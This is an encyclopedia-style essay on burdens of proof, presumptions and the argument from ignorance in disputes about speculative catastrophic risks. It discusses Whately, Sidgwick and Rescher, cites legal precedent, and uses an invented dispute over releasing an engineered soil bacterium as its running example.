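# Burden of proof and presumption in disputes about speculative catastrophic risks

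## What a burden of proof is, and what makes a risk speculative

A burden of proof is the requirement that a party to a dispute support its position or lose by default. Courts have detailed rules about who carries it, but public arguments about new technologies mostly have none. When someone warns that a technology could cause a catastrophe and the evidence is limited, each side tends to tell the other to prove its case. Logicians, lawyers and regulators have all studied which of these demands is fair, though they have not always meant the same thing by "burden of proof".

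In an invented case, a laboratory has engineered a soil bacterium that helps crops take up nitrogen, and it wants to release the bacterium on farms. A critic says the bacterium might spread beyond the fields, crowd out the microbes that plants depend on and destroy crops worldwide. Nobody has run a trial. The laboratory tells the critic to prove that the bacterium is dangerous, the critic tells the laboratory to prove that it is safe, and a regulator has to decide whether to allow the release.

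Suppose the regulator puts the burden of proof on the critic. If the critic doesn't meet it, the laboratory prevails without having shown anything. There is a presumption that the bacterium is safe, which means that this claim is accepted until someone gives sufficient reason against it. The logician Richard Whately insisted in 1828 that a presumption is different from a judgement of probability. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) quotes the passage, in which he says that the favoured claim already occupies the ground and "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it". On his account, a regulator could presume safety without thinking it especially likely.

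The standard of proof is how strong a party's support must be to meet its burden. In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) lists the three standards that American courts recognise: a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The choice of standard can matter as much as the choice of who carries the burden. Suppose the regulator reviews all the available evidence and has a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) of one in a hundred that release would cause the catastrophe. On that evidence, a critic who had to show that the catastrophe was more likely than not would fail, and so would a laboratory that had to show that release was 99.9 percent likely to be safe.

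The default action is what the regulator does with an application when neither side meets its burden, such as permitting or forbidding the release. Without evidence from a trial, the default action may well decide the outcome.

### Producing evidence and persuading the judge

Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two. A party with the burden of production must offer some evidence for its claim. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince whoever decides the case, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

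This difference decided *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*, a 1994 U.S. Supreme Court case. Andrew Ondecko had worked as a coal miner for 31 years and claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. The medical evidence was evenly balanced, so the outcome depended on the rule for ties. An administrative judge awarded him benefits under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, which resolved ties in the claimant's favor. The Supreme Court rejected that rule six to three. A 1946 statute put the "burden of proof" on the party seeking an order, and the majority read the phrase as the burden of persuasion, which meant that a claimant loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

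The majority traced the distinction back to a Massachusetts judgment of 1833. Under that judgment, once a party has made out a prima facie case, meaning one with enough support to stand until the other side answers it, the opponent has to produce evidence, but the first party must still persuade the court in the end. Presumptions in American federal civil trials work similarly. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (1975), the party facing a presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion does not shift. The two burdens can even begin with different parties. *§ 4.05 Key Points*, an American legal summary, gives the example of self-defence. In some jurisdictions, the accused must first produce evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

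A regulator could treat the bacterium in the same way. The critic would first have to produce some evidence, such as a documented case of a related microbe travelling far beyond the fields where farmers applied it. The laboratory would then have to persuade the regulator that its own strain will not do the same. This would settle part of the dispute, because the regulator may be able to meet both sides' demands. A laboratory that says "prove it is dangerous" may only want the critic to bring some evidence before anyone spends years on testing, and a critic who says "prove it is safe" may only want the regulator to rule against the laboratory if the evidence is evenly balanced.

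"Burden of proof" remained ambiguous even after the Court tried to settle its meaning. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, use the term for the burden of production, so a plaintiff who bears it loses if no one introduces any evidence. In the bacterium example, there is so little evidence that either burden could decide the outcome.

### Having evidence and presenting it

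Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster distinguish two burdens of proof. An attitudinal burden is the requirement to have enough evidence for what one believes or does, even if nobody has asked for a defence of it. A dialectical burden is the requirement to present evidence at a given point in a discussion. This second kind matters in court, because a court can weigh only the evidence that someone presents. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster compare the two burdens to visa rules. A foreigner needs a visa to be in the United States at all, but has to show it only in certain places, such as Newark airport.

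A party can meet one of these burdens without meeting the other. Suppose the laboratory's biologists know from the strain's design that it cannot live without a nutrient that soil lacks. They may then have enough evidence to believe that it will not spread. If the laboratory treats the design as a trade secret and shows the regulator nothing, it has met its attitudinal burden but not its dialectical one.

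The critic may be in the opposite position. A well-argued paper on the related microbe could meet the critic's burden at that stage of the discussion, so that the laboratory would owe a reply, but still fall far short of what anyone needs in order to believe that the world's crops will die. For Aijaz and colleagues, the amount of evidence a person must have depends on the attitude the person takes toward a claim. Treating it as a hypothesis worth exploring takes less evidence than believing it, and an action that would be extremely risky if the claim were false usually takes more. So a critic can have enough evidence to say that the bacterium *might* destroy crops and ought to be tested, but not enough to say that it *will* destroy them.

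The distinction also clarifies what it means for a burden to shift. In another of their examples, a drill sergeant refuses to believe that a recruit is in pain. The recruit points out that a girder fell on him, and now the sergeant has to give a reason for his doubt. Only a dialectical burden can shift like this. An attitudinal burden stays with the person who holds the belief, even after that person has met it, much as a traveller who has a visa still needs one. If the critic says the burden has shifted to the laboratory, this means at most that the laboratory should speak next, and the critic's own beliefs still need as much evidence as before.

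Dialectical burdens also differ in weight. According to Aijaz and colleagues, the weight depends on how strict the standard is, how pressing the obligation is, and how easily a well-informed person could meet it. A prosecutor with conclusive evidence and a prosecutor who alleges a poison that takes twenty years to show effects face the same standard, but the second must do much more to meet it. The critic of the bacterium resembles the second prosecutor, having neither the organism nor any trial data, whereas the laboratory at least has the organism. This is a practical reason to ask the laboratory for evidence first, just as tax authorities ask taxpayers for their income records. It holds even for people who dispute that danger alone justifies an uneven burden.

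### The argument from ignorance

To argue from ignorance is to infer that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. The laboratory does this if it says that no one has shown that the bacterium spreads, so it doesn't, and the critic does it by saying that no one has shown that the bacterium is safe, so it is dangerous. Before any trial, both premises are true, but the conclusions contradict each other. At least one conclusion must therefore be false, and the regulator can't tell which from the form of the arguments.

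John Locke, who gave the argument its Latin name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, in 1690, meant something milder by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* explains that he described a debater who demands that an opponent either accept the proof on offer or produce a better one, and that he did not call this a fallacy. The move is common in disputes about technology. A critic with a computer model of the spread may challenge the laboratory to accept it or build a better one. Even if the laboratory can't build a better one, the critic's model could still be wrong.

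Most later logicians do not condemn every argument from ignorance. Hinton (2018) distinguishes two uses of the term. The first is for a deductive fallacy, since a lack of evidence against a claim can never strictly prove it. The second is for a form of tentative reasoning that is sometimes good. Walton's example of the second is a customer who sues a dry cleaner over a lost dress. She has no receipt, and the cleaner's books have no record of the dress. The judge finds for the cleaner, and Walton thinks this is reasonable because the customer had the burden of proof. She would have committed the fallacy if she had argued that she must have delivered the dress because the cleaner could not prove otherwise.

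The example supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. It shows what the judge should order. Whether the woman took her dress to the cleaner is another matter, and perhaps she did. Tuzet (2015) draws the line that is needed here: in a trial, missing evidence can support a conclusion about what is plausibly true, or it can trigger a rule about what the court should *take* as true. The laboratory and the critic both go wrong when they treat a conclusion of the second sort as though it were one of the first. (Missing evidence sometimes does bear on the facts, but how much depends on how hard anyone has looked, and in this case nobody has.)

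According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), Walton also observes that the fallacy tends to arise in practice when someone reverses the burden of proof and the reversed burden is then hard to meet. Both parties to the bacterium dispute could be accused of this. A critic can demand proof that no strain of the organism will ever spread anywhere, which no finite set of tests could supply, and a laboratory can demand proof of a worldwide disaster, which only a release could provide.

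### What makes a risk speculative

A risk is speculative when the case for it rests on theory, analogy or partial evidence, and no one has observed the harm itself. The word describes the evidence, not the probability, so a speculative risk may be larger than many well-documented ones.

Insurers can estimate next year's road accidents from records of millions of past ones, without settling why drivers crash. Nobody has a record of engineered bacteria destroying the world's crops, so the estimate has to come from an account of how it would happen, and the parties usually dispute that account. For the critic to be right, the bacterium must survive outdoors, travel between continents, outcompete the native microbes, harm many species of crop, and do all this faster than farmers and governments can respond. A person who gives each of these five steps an even chance, assuming the earlier ones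 have happened, gets an overall probability of about 3 percent, while someone who gives each step one chance in ten gets one in 100,000. The two could agree on every laboratory measurement made so far and still differ by a factor of about 3,000. Either figure could also be too low, since it covers only one route to disaster and there may be others that neither person has thought of.

Often there is also only one trial. Engineers can crash a hundred cars to learn how cars crash, but a bacterium that has spread through the world's soils cannot be recalled. Only releasing it would settle whether it destroys crops worldwide, and a bad result would come too late to prevent the harm. Smaller tests can still answer part of the question. A greenhouse trial could show that the strain dies within a week in ordinary soil, which would refute the first step of the critic's argument. If the strain survived,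 the later steps would remain open.

For these reasons, who bears the burden matters more here than in most disputes. In an ordinary lawsuit, the burden settles cases that remain close after both sides have presented their evidence. With a speculative risk, neither side may be able to get the evidence a strict standard requires, so whoever bears the burden can expect to lose. Walton thinks burdens of proof typically arise in such situations, where someone has to act before knowledge, or even a decent probability, is available, and where doing nothing is also a choice with consequences.

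### Three questions in one dispute

When the laboratory and the critic demand proof from each other, they are disputing what to believe about the bacterium, who must argue next, and what to do in the meantime.

A person can act on a proposition without believing it, even in small matters. Bodlović gives the example of Anne, who must leave the house at once when the forecast chance of rain is 50 percent. She takes an umbrella because carrying it unnecessarily is less of a nuisance than getting soaked. She acts on the proposition that it will rain, though the forecast gives her no more reason to believe it than to disbelieve it. Legal presumptions are often practical in this way. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, describes the presumptions courts use as instructions on how to proceed until someone has met a particular burden of evidence.

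Unlike Anne, the regulator can usually wait and order a test. It might hold a credence of one in a hundred that the bacterium would destroy crops, ask the laboratory to argue next because the laboratory has the strain, and forbid the release until someone has run a greenhouse trial. Another regulator with the same credence might permit the release because a famine is under way and there is no time for a trial before the harvest. Neither is being inconsistent. The laboratory would be wrong to treat the low credence as sufficient grounds for release, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing the world's crops may be too high. The critic also cannot cite the first regulator's ban as evidence that the bacterium is dangerous.

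## Alfred Sidgwick against presumptions that bind everyone

The English logician Alfred Sidgwick (1850–1943, not the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick) argued that outside courts and similar institutions, neither side of a dispute can impose on the other a rule about whose claim stands until it is disproved. A laboratory that tells its critic to "prove it is dangerous" assumes such a rule in its own favor, as does a critic who tells the laboratory to "prove it is safe." Sidgwick was answering Richard Whately, whose account of presumption is still the starting point for most writers on the subject.

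### Whately's presumptions and how they conflict

Whately was an archbishop, and his *Elements of Rhetoric* is a practical book about arguing in public. He advises speakers to work out at the start which side has the presumption. He compares a speaker who has it to troops in a fortress, who can hold off any attack from inside but may lose if they march out to fight. So he thinks a man who faces an unsupported accusation should deny it and challenge his accuser to prove it. If the man gathers evidence of his innocence instead, it will probably fall short of certainty and may make him look guilty.

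Whately illustrates the difference between a presumption and a judgement of probability with a criminal trial. When a court presumes a prisoner innocent, it only requires the accusers to make their case. It does not estimate that most prisoners are innocent. Nor does it take his innocence for granted, since it would then have to release him at once. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, list the other presumptions that Whately finds. One favours people's right to the property they possess, another favours "every existing institution", and a third opposes anything "contrary to the prevailing opinion". Whately protects institutions because he thinks a change is not a good in itself, so whoever wants one should show cause.

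One presumption can also rebut another. In Whately's example, someone proposes lifting an old restriction and is told that there is a presumption against every change. The reformer can answer that "every Restriction is in itself an evil", and so this one should be lifted unless its defenders show that it prevents a greater evil.

The existing state of affairs is clear in that example, but with a new technology it often isn't. Suppose no law yet covers engineered soil bacteria and the critic proposes a ban. The ban would be both a restriction and a change in the law, so both of Whately's presumptions favour the laboratory. But releasing the bacteria would change what lives in the soil, so the presumption against change favours the critic if we take the soil, rather than the law, as the existing state of affairs.

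Whately has no method for settling this. He allows that some presumptions are stronger than others, but he relies on "a moderate portion of common-sense" to show where a presumption lies. Godden and Walton point out that arguers have nothing better to go on when two presumptions conflict. Deferring to experts does not help much either. Whately accepts a presumption in favour of the most eminent people in a field, but also a presumption that experts are biased towards whatever raises them above everyone else, and he thinks the second is often as strong as the first. The laboratory's biologists, for example, know the strain better than anyone but also have the most to gain from its release.

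He even lets the presumption differ from person to person. A member of the Church of England and a Presbyterian should each stay in his own church until he has a good reason to leave. By this reasoning, an agronomist and an ecologist whose professions disagree about engineered microbes could each rightly claim the presumption.

### Sidgwick's argument

Sidgwick replied in *Fallacies* (1883), and Hansen's anthology *Presumptions and burdens of proof* reprints the relevant chapter. In *Alfred Sidgwick's 'rogative' approach to argumentation*, Nielsen (1999) calls Sidgwick a largely neglected precursor of modern argumentation theory. Walton (1999), in *Commentary on F S Nielsen*, recalls thinking for quite a while that nobody else was interested in him.

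On Sidgwick's account of presumptions, someone who asserts a belief that has a "fair presumption" in its favour, or that agrees with prevailing opinion, need not produce evidence, and whoever doubts it must show cause. A rule like this needs somebody with the authority to make it. A court has that authority and may find the arrangement convenient. But outside "certain artificial institutions", Sidgwick says, nobody has it, and "argument in general cannot undertake to be bound by" whatever one person or another considers a fair presumption. So when Whately says that common sense favours existing institutions, he is giving an opinion that his opponent may not share. If many people do share it, Sidgwick suspects that citing the presumption is only an appeal to popularity.

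Philosophers still announce rules of this kind. Aijaz and colleagues quote Bill Lycan, who holds that a theorist who calls something impossible "owes us an argument" unless the impossibility is obvious. Lycan's rule would burden a laboratory that said its bacterium *cannot* spread worldwide. The laboratory could ask, with Sidgwick, who made the rule binding on it. (Even if the laboratory accepted the rule, the critic would gain little, because "worldwide spread is possible" is a much weaker claim than "worldwide spread is likely".)

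Sidgwick's argument works best against people who try to gain an advantage just by declaring a presumption. In *Being a Correct Presumption vs. Being Presumably the Case*, Bermejo-Luque (2016) repeats James Freeman's example of a speaker who says, "I presume that slavery is morally acceptable; correct me if I'm wrong." If presuming something were enough to shift the burden of proof, anyone could shift it at will. Bermejo-Luque concludes that only a *correct* presumption can shift it, which leaves open what makes a presumption correct.

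The argument is weaker against what lawyers call presumptions of fact, which people draw from experience, than against presumptions of law, which a statute or its equivalent imposes whether or not they are probable. In an example that Bermejo-Luque takes from David Kaiser, the police arrest a man who has stolen goods on him and is trying to leave the country. His guilt is a natural presumption, although no legal rule compels anyone to make it. Suppose, similarly, that twenty earlier engineered strains had all died within a month of leaving the greenhouse. The laboratory could presume, without anyone's authority, that the new strain will die too. The twenty strains would give the critic a reason to agree, which the critic could answer by pointing out that the new strain is hardier. Sidgwick can accept presumptions like this one, because they are ordinary evidence and impose no rule.

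### The penalty for misplacing the burden

Sidgwick thinks that nobody can enforce the burden of proof and that ignoring it has only minor consequences. "No penalty follows the misplacement of the burden of proof", he writes, except that the claim stays untested and an inquiring audience stays unconvinced. Asking for proof is therefore asking a favour. *The Application of Logic* (1910) adds that nobody can be compelled to argue at all. A person accused of making a rash assertion may want to rebut the charge, especially before a large audience, but may also decide that it is not worth the trouble.

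Failing to convince an audience can have practical consequences, though. *Burdens of persuasion and proof in everyday argumentation* (2010) discusses an example by John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on the law of evidence. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B opposes it. M will invest only on learning that the investment is profitable. If M remains in doubt, A gets no money and B wins, although there is no judge and nobody has announced a presumption. Wigmore calls A's burden the risk of nonpersuasion. Sidgwick describes the same consequence, but for A it means losing the investment. A laboratory that needs a permit and a critic who needs the legislature to pass a ban are both in A's position.

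Sidgwick's phrase "if inquiring" also matters, because an audience that does not inquire may believe the bolder speaker. Leaving a claim untested can be the most harmful outcome when the risk is speculative, yet his penalty falls on debaters. If the laboratory and the critic both fail to convince anyone, the default action takes effect, and the people who then lose a harvest or go without a useful bacterium may have taken no part in the argument.

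Still, Sidgwick is right about what a failure to give proof shows. He relies on what he calls a "natural law", that an unsupported assertion may be true or false, and draws two corollaries. The first is that the more intelligent an audience is, the harder it will be to persuade its members that they are "bound" to disprove a bare assertion or explain it away. So the laboratory does not have to refute a critic who says only that the bacterium will destroy all crops, nor does the critic have to refute a bare claim of safety. The second is that "the absence of a reason is no conclusive condemnation of the assertion made", which rules out the argument from ignorance for both sides.

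Instead of fighting over the burden, Sidgwick proposes looking for what he calls the previous question, a point that the other side overlooked on the way to its conclusion. He observes that in a long dispute every objection meets an answer, every answer raises a new question, and the burden keeps passing from side to side. The laboratory might say that its strain cannot live without a certain nutrient. The critic asks whether manured fields contain that nutrient. The laboratory says that they contain too little, and the critic asks how little is too little. They are now discussing something they could measure. Walton describes this approach as one in which criticisms are objections and requests for clarification, and the speaker has the final say on what he meant to assert. It suits inquiry better than decision, since by Sidgwick's own account disputes usually go on for a long time or come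 back later in a slightly altered form, while a regulator may have to decide before the next planting season.

### How much proof each claim needs

Even if no general rule favours one side, an audience has to decide how much support to ask for. Godden and Walton report that Sidgwick names three things to consider about any assertion: how likely a mistake is, how likely "falsification" is, and how important the assertion is.

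The critic is likely to make mistakes, because the claim of worldwide crop loss depends on five steps and fails if any of them fails. The critic also does not have the organism, whereas the laboratory can observe it directly. But the laboratory's claim that the strain is safe covers every soil, every climate and all the bacterium's descendants, some of which may mutate until they no longer need the missing nutrient. Each side can reduce the proof it needs by making a narrower claim that is much less likely to be wrong. The laboratory could claim only that the strain dies within a week in ordinary soil, and the critic could claim only that nobody has shown why it could not survive.

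Sidgwick presumably uses "falsification" to mean deliberate misstatement. (Philosophers of science now use the word for refuting a theory by observation.) The laboratory has a product to sell and controls the records of its own trials, so it has both a motive and an opportunity to mislead. The critic may also have a motive, such as publicity or money from a rival firm. But if the critic's argument uses only published findings, the critic can hide little, because anyone can check it. The laboratory could gain the same advantage by letting outsiders run its greenhouse trial. Whately's worry about expert bias is more useful here than it was as a presumption, because it bears on how carefully to check particular people's evidence.

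The importance of the assertion is harder to apply. Sidgwick offers his considerations as a guide to how much proof an assertion requires, so he presumably means that a more important assertion requires more. But the laboratory's claim denies what the critic's claim affirms, so the two are equally important. People who wrongly believed the critic might give up a bacterium that could have fed millions, and people who wrongly believed the laboratory might lose the crops. Importance alone therefore raises the requirement equally for both claims.

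Yet a grave warning often seems to deserve attention on *less* evidence. If a stranger knocks and says there is a parcel on the step, the householder may finish dinner first. If the stranger says the roof is on fire, the householder goes out to look, even if this message is no more credible, because looking takes little effort and the house is worth a great deal. The householder would still want to see smoke before letting anyone spray water into the bedrooms. Similarly, importance lowers the proof the critic needs to get a greenhouse trial, but it doesn't make the critic's prediction more probable. Whether it lowers the proof needed for a permanent ban depends on how much harm a mistaken ban and a mistaken release would each do.

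On another argument, a warning's importance is a reason to doubt it. *Pascal's mugging solved*, a forum post, discusses a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens an astronomically large harm. The post argues that the larger the threatened harm, the more likely it is that the mugger chose its size for effect, and so the less likely it is that the threat is real. In Sidgwick's terms, the importance of an assertion would raise the likelihood of falsification. One reply to the post is that a mugger could choose a threat for effect and still be telling the truth.

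The argument has some force against a critic who predicts a larger disaster each time the regulator declines to act. It is much weaker against a critic who derives the loss of the world's crops from stated steps, because this critic did not freely choose the size of the harm and others can check the steps. A critic who asks only for a trial also has less to gain from exaggerating than one who asks for money.

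### Whether regulators supply the missing authority

Sidgwick's argument depends on no one having authority over open argument, but a regulator does have authority over its applicants. A law may require an applicant to show that a product is safe and refuse a permit to one who shows nothing, so the burden is binding. Sidgwick could agree, because he exempted institutions with their own rules. In American law, an agency needs legal authority to assign a burden. In Andrew Ondecko's black lung case, the Department of Labor lost its rule for deciding cases with evenly balanced evidence because a statute had already assigned the burden.

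But a regulator's authority covers only the parties who come before it, and bacteria cross borders. If one country presumes that engineered strains are safe and its neighbour presumes that they are dangerous, neither rule binds the other country. Godden and Walton note that Whately's model also fails where competing institutions disagree. A regulator's rule also settles only what the regulator will do, not what anyone should believe about the bacterium.

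Somebody also has to choose the rule. Wexler and Effron, in *Burden of Proof and Cause of Action*, argue that every burden the law places on one side benefits the other, and that the burden of proof is therefore a matter of substance and not just of procedure. A legislature that makes laboratories prove safety gives their critics an advantage and should be able to justify it. While the legislature is still debating the rule, neither side can appeal to it, and the debate is the kind of open argument Sidgwick had in mind. Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, discusses Richard Gaskins's thesis that arguments from ignorance that shift the burden of proof are characteristic of modern discourse. When nobody has the authority to decide who bears the burden, each side can demand proof from the other and refuse to provide its own. The objection therefore succeeds for laws already in force,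 but it does not help anyone decide what the law should be.

### Whether asserting something creates an obligation

Sidgwick also denied that anyone is obliged to prove an assertion, except by a wish to set an inquiring mind at rest or "avoid the imputation of empty boasting". Many later theorists disagree. Bodlović (2020) describes the burden of proof, broadly understood, as an obligation to support one's position once somebody challenges it. Godden and Walton suggest that this obligation comes from the act of asserting and not from any presumption. A speaker who asserts something puts it forward as true, and should be ready to give reasons for it or take it back.

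This seems right, at least when other people will rely on the assertion. If the laboratory tells farmers that its bacterium is safe and then refuses to say why, the farmers can fairly accuse it of more than bad manners. Fred Kauffeld's theory of presumption, which Godden and Walton discuss, helps explain this. In his view, people presume that something is true because someone else would risk criticism, regret or a loss of esteem if it were not. Farmers may presume that the laboratory has tested the strain, since it would be disgraced if it had not. Sidgwick mentions the same kind of pressure when he speaks of empty boasting, but treats it as a private wish.

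Being entitled to rely on someone is still not evidence that the person has done the job. Godden and Walton imagine a soldier who has a duty to raise the flag at dawn but tends to oversleep. Others are entitled to expect the flag but have no good reason to believe it will be up. Farmers who know that the laboratory has skipped tests before are in the same position.

The obligation to support one's claims also gives neither side a presumption. The laboratory has asserted safety and the critic has asserted danger, so each must give reasons for its own claim. Theorists have tried to break this symmetry by looking at who spoke first. In Gary Cronkhite's model, which Godden and Walton also review, whoever initiates a dispute takes on the burden of proof, and the position under attack gets the presumption. The burden would then fall on the laboratory if a press release about safety started the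 dispute and on the critic if a published warning did, but who spoke first is a poor basis for deciding what to do about the world's crops.

A party might try to escape the obligation by asserting nothing. The critic can only ask what would stop the bacterium from spreading, and the laboratory can only apply to release it. Asking a question commits the critic to less than asserting something would. The laboratory gains less from asserting nothing, because proposing a course of action carries its own burden, as Godden and Wells (2022) argue in *Burdens of Proposing*. A critic who goes on to propose a ban also takes on such a burden.

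Houtlosser (2003), in *Commentary on Hansen*, traces the force of presumptions to the conventions that govern all communication, so they need no special authority. In his account, whatever the parties already accept between them has the status of a presumption. The laboratory and the critic may agree, for instance, that plants depend on soil microbes, and either can then use that premise without proving it. This partly answers Sidgwick, since the two have bound themselves. But they can bind themselves only to what they agree on, and they disagree about whether the bacterium is safe. They can still use their shared premises and their obligations to defend what they assert to work out who should reply at a given moment, and Nicholas Rescher built his theory of the burden of proof around that narrower task.

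## Nicholas Rescher on how a burden is placed and shifted

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1928–2024) held that whoever puts forward a thesis has the burden of supporting it until the dispute ends. He distinguished this from the burden of answering the other side's latest evidence, which passes back and forth. His account is good at showing who should speak next in a dispute about a risky technology, but less good at showing who should have had the initial burden.

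Rescher set out the theory in *Dialectics: A Controversy-Oriented Approach to the Theory of Knowledge* (1977). He began with how people in a dispute convince one another. Philosophers of knowledge had usually asked how a person can become certain of something, and Rescher thought this question made people forget that building knowledge is a shared enterprise. He returned to the subject in *Presumption and the Practices of Tentative Cognition* (2006), which covers in more detail what makes a presumption good.

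### The burden that stays and the burden that moves

As Godden and Walton recount, Rescher took his model from Roman law, where the burden of proof lay with the side that made the allegation. In his model, anyone who starts a dispute by asserting a thesis has the initiating burden, which is to support that thesis with argument. If the laboratory begins by asserting that its bacterium is safe, it keeps this burden throughout the dispute, whatever happens.

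The evidential burden is the burden of replying to contrary evidence. A side that has produced weighty enough evidence has a provisional case, which lawyers call a prima facie case. So when the laboratory has made a provisional case for safety, the critic must answer it or lose. The critic can answer by showing that the laboratory's evidence is inadequate, without proving that the bacterium is dangerous, and the laboratory must then reply. Godden and Walton note that Rescher's two burdens roughly match the legal burdens of persuasion and production.

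*Dialectics* also gives the two sides different moves, based on the formal disputations that medieval universities used for teaching. The proponent, who advances the thesis, can assert things outright. The opponent can only assert them cautiously, in effect saying "for all you have shown, this is so". Both can argue from what generally happens. The laboratory might say that engineered strains generally die in soil and that its bacterium is an engineered strain. The critic might answer that strains that feed a crop generally survive, and that for all the laboratory has shown, its bacterium would feed one. The laboratory must be able to support its claim about its bacterium, while the critic has only pointed to a possibility that the laboratory has not ruled out. This makes the opponent's job much easier, so it matters a great deal which side gets that role.

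### When an argument is strong enough to need an answer

According to Rescher, to presume something is to accept it without the further information ordinarily needed to establish it. In one of his examples, there is a standing presumption that someone who has been missing for seven years is dead. John Smith has been missing that long, so a court may presume that he is dead, and it treats him as dead unless something suggests fraud or deception. Rescher thinks that every presumption about a particular case depends on a general rule like this one. A relative who thinks Smith is alive can rebut the presumption without attacking the rule. A letter that Smith posted last week would be enough, and the rule would still apply to other missing people.

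Some writers call this reasoning an argument from ignorance. Rescher prefers to call it an argument *in* ignorance, because the court has to reason despite its ignorance but does not use that ignorance as a premise. The laboratory would be reasoning in Rescher's way, without committing the fallacy, if it said that engineered strains generally die and that no one has given a reason to think this one is an exception.

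The most important general rule for speculative risks is Rescher's standing presumption "in favor of the usual, normal, customary course of things". Where several rival claims remain, the presumption favours the most plausible one until someone shows that another is more plausible. Plausibility depends partly on who makes the claim. Suppose a soil microbiologist with no stake in the product has correctly predicted what happened to many earlier strains and expects this one to die. If the only contrary opinion comes from an anonymous website, the microbiologist's claim gets the presumption. It could lose the presumption if an ecologist with an equally good record disagreed.

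According to a review of his 2006 book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Rescher tried to say whose authority should count by giving special standing to the people whom a community's most esteemed members esteem. The reviewer objects that these people can also be wrong, and that Rescher never explains why we should stop with them rather than ask whom *they* esteem.

### The bacterium dispute in eight moves

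Suppose the laboratory applies for a permit, which makes it the proponent, and the regulator will decide the matter when the hearing closes.

1. The laboratory asserts that its bacterium is safe to release. The laboratory also owes the next move, because it has started the dispute and has given no support for its thesis.
2. The laboratory argues that engineered soil strains generally die within a month of release, as twenty earlier ones did, and that its bacterium is an engineered soil strain. The critic owes a reply, because the rule and the fact that this strain seems to fall under it make a provisional case.
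3. The critic answers that this strain might be different. The critic still owes a reply, because any strain might be different, and a rule about what generally happens already allows for exceptions.
4. The critic points out that none of the twenty strains fed a crop. Microbes that do so tend to last, because the roots feed them in return, and one of them has spread far beyond the fields where farmers applied it. The laboratory owes a reply, because the critic has now given a specific reason to think that the rule does not cover this strain.
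5. The laboratory discloses that its strain cannot live without a certain nutrient and submits soil surveys that found none of it. The critic owes a reply, because a microbe that lacks a nutrient it needs will generally die even if roots supply it with other things.
6. The critic submits measurements that show the nutrient in manured fields. The laboratory owes a reply, because its case depended on the nutrient being absent.
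7. The laboratory puts the strain in manured soil in a greenhouse, and the strain dies within a week. The critic owes a reply, because the trial suggests that manured soil contains too little of the nutrient.
8. The critic cites a published case in which a bacterium of similar design mutated and began to make its own missing nutrient. The laboratory owes a reply, because a week in one greenhouse is too short to rule out a rare mutation.

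The evidential burden shifts six times, while the initiating burden stays with the laboratory. If the regulator closed the hearing after move 7, the laboratory would win, because the critic would not have answered its case. The laboratory would lose if the hearing closed after move 8, even though the critic would not have shown that this strain will mutate, let alone that it will destroy the world's crops.

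Move 3 is a common kind of reply in public disputes, and Rescher gives a clear reason to disregard it. After move 8, the laboratory could make the equally poor reply that nobody has proved the strain dangerous. That is true, but the critic was only trying to show that the laboratory had not proved it safe.

### Why a dispute has to stop somewhere

The critic could continue after move 8 by objecting that the new gene might pass to another species, or that the strain might survive in compost. The critic could also question the evidence behind earlier moves, for instance by asking how the laboratory knows its soil survey instruments were accurate. If the laboratory cites a calibration test, the critic can ask about the test.

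If every reason needed support from another reason that was already established, nobody could ever meet a burden of proof, and whoever had the initiating burden would always lose. Rescher makes a similar point about inquiry in *Presumption and Inquiry* (2006), arguing that observations could never get an inquiry started if they had to be established as true before anyone could use them. We could look for truths that need no support, or give up and become sceptics, but Rescher prefers to accept some claims provisionally. The regulator can presume that a properly maintained instrument is accurate, and a critic who doubts this has to give a specific reason, such as a wrong reading on a known sample.

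This lets each line of questioning stop at claims that nobody has a specific reason to doubt, but it doesn't stop a critic who keeps finding specific reasons. In *Cognitive Presumption and Truth*, Rescher (2006) accepts that all the relevant information is "virtually never" in, so a regulator eventually has to close the hearing without it. *Dialectics* has a section on the need for some process to end a controversy.

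However, what the regulator has reason to believe depends on why the hearing closes. If it closes because the critic has run out of specific doubts, the regulator has some reason to believe that the strain is safe. If it closes because the planting season has arrived, the regulator has a reason to decide but no better grounds for belief than before. This difference fits Rescher's distinction between cognitive presumptions, which fill gaps in what we know, and practical presumptions, which guide decisions. A court makes a practical presumption when it presumes that a missing man is dead so that his heirs can inherit.

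In *Presumptions, burdens of proof, and explanations*, Bodlović (2020) argues that the standard account of presumption, which he attributes to Rescher among others, gives too little weight to this distinction. On that account, every presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever rejects it. Bodlović thinks only practical presumptions do so in the strict sense, by requiring the opponent to argue for a position. Someone who rejects a cognitive presumption has a looser duty to give some kind of reasoning. He adds that practical presumptions do not stop the regress of reasons, which seems right. A law requiring the regulator to permit anything nobody has proved dangerous would end the hearing, but the critic could keep asking why anyone should think the bacterium safe.

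### Whether normal experience favours the safety claim

The world's crops as a whole have survived every microbe that has reached them, and farmers expect to harvest again next year. If presumption favours what usually happens, the laboratory seems to have a strong presumption on its side before it says anything about its strain.

The first difficulty for the laboratory is that Rescher's *Presumption in Science and Beyond* (2006) treats such a presumption in favor of regularity and uniformity as a rule for conducting inquiry, not a fact about nature. A scientist who expects the future to resemble the past is following a good working rule, but this does not show that the future will resemble the past. The laboratory therefore needs to explain why the rule is a good one to use here.

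Rescher judges a rule of presumption by how well it performs overall. In *Validating Cognitive Presumptions*, Rescher (2006) says that if a presumption proves false in a particular case, this is "a misfortune rather than a mistake", provided the rule behind it was sound. The rule that missing people are presumed dead after seven years suits this test because courts can apply it to many people, see how often one of them comes home, and perhaps change the seven years to ten.

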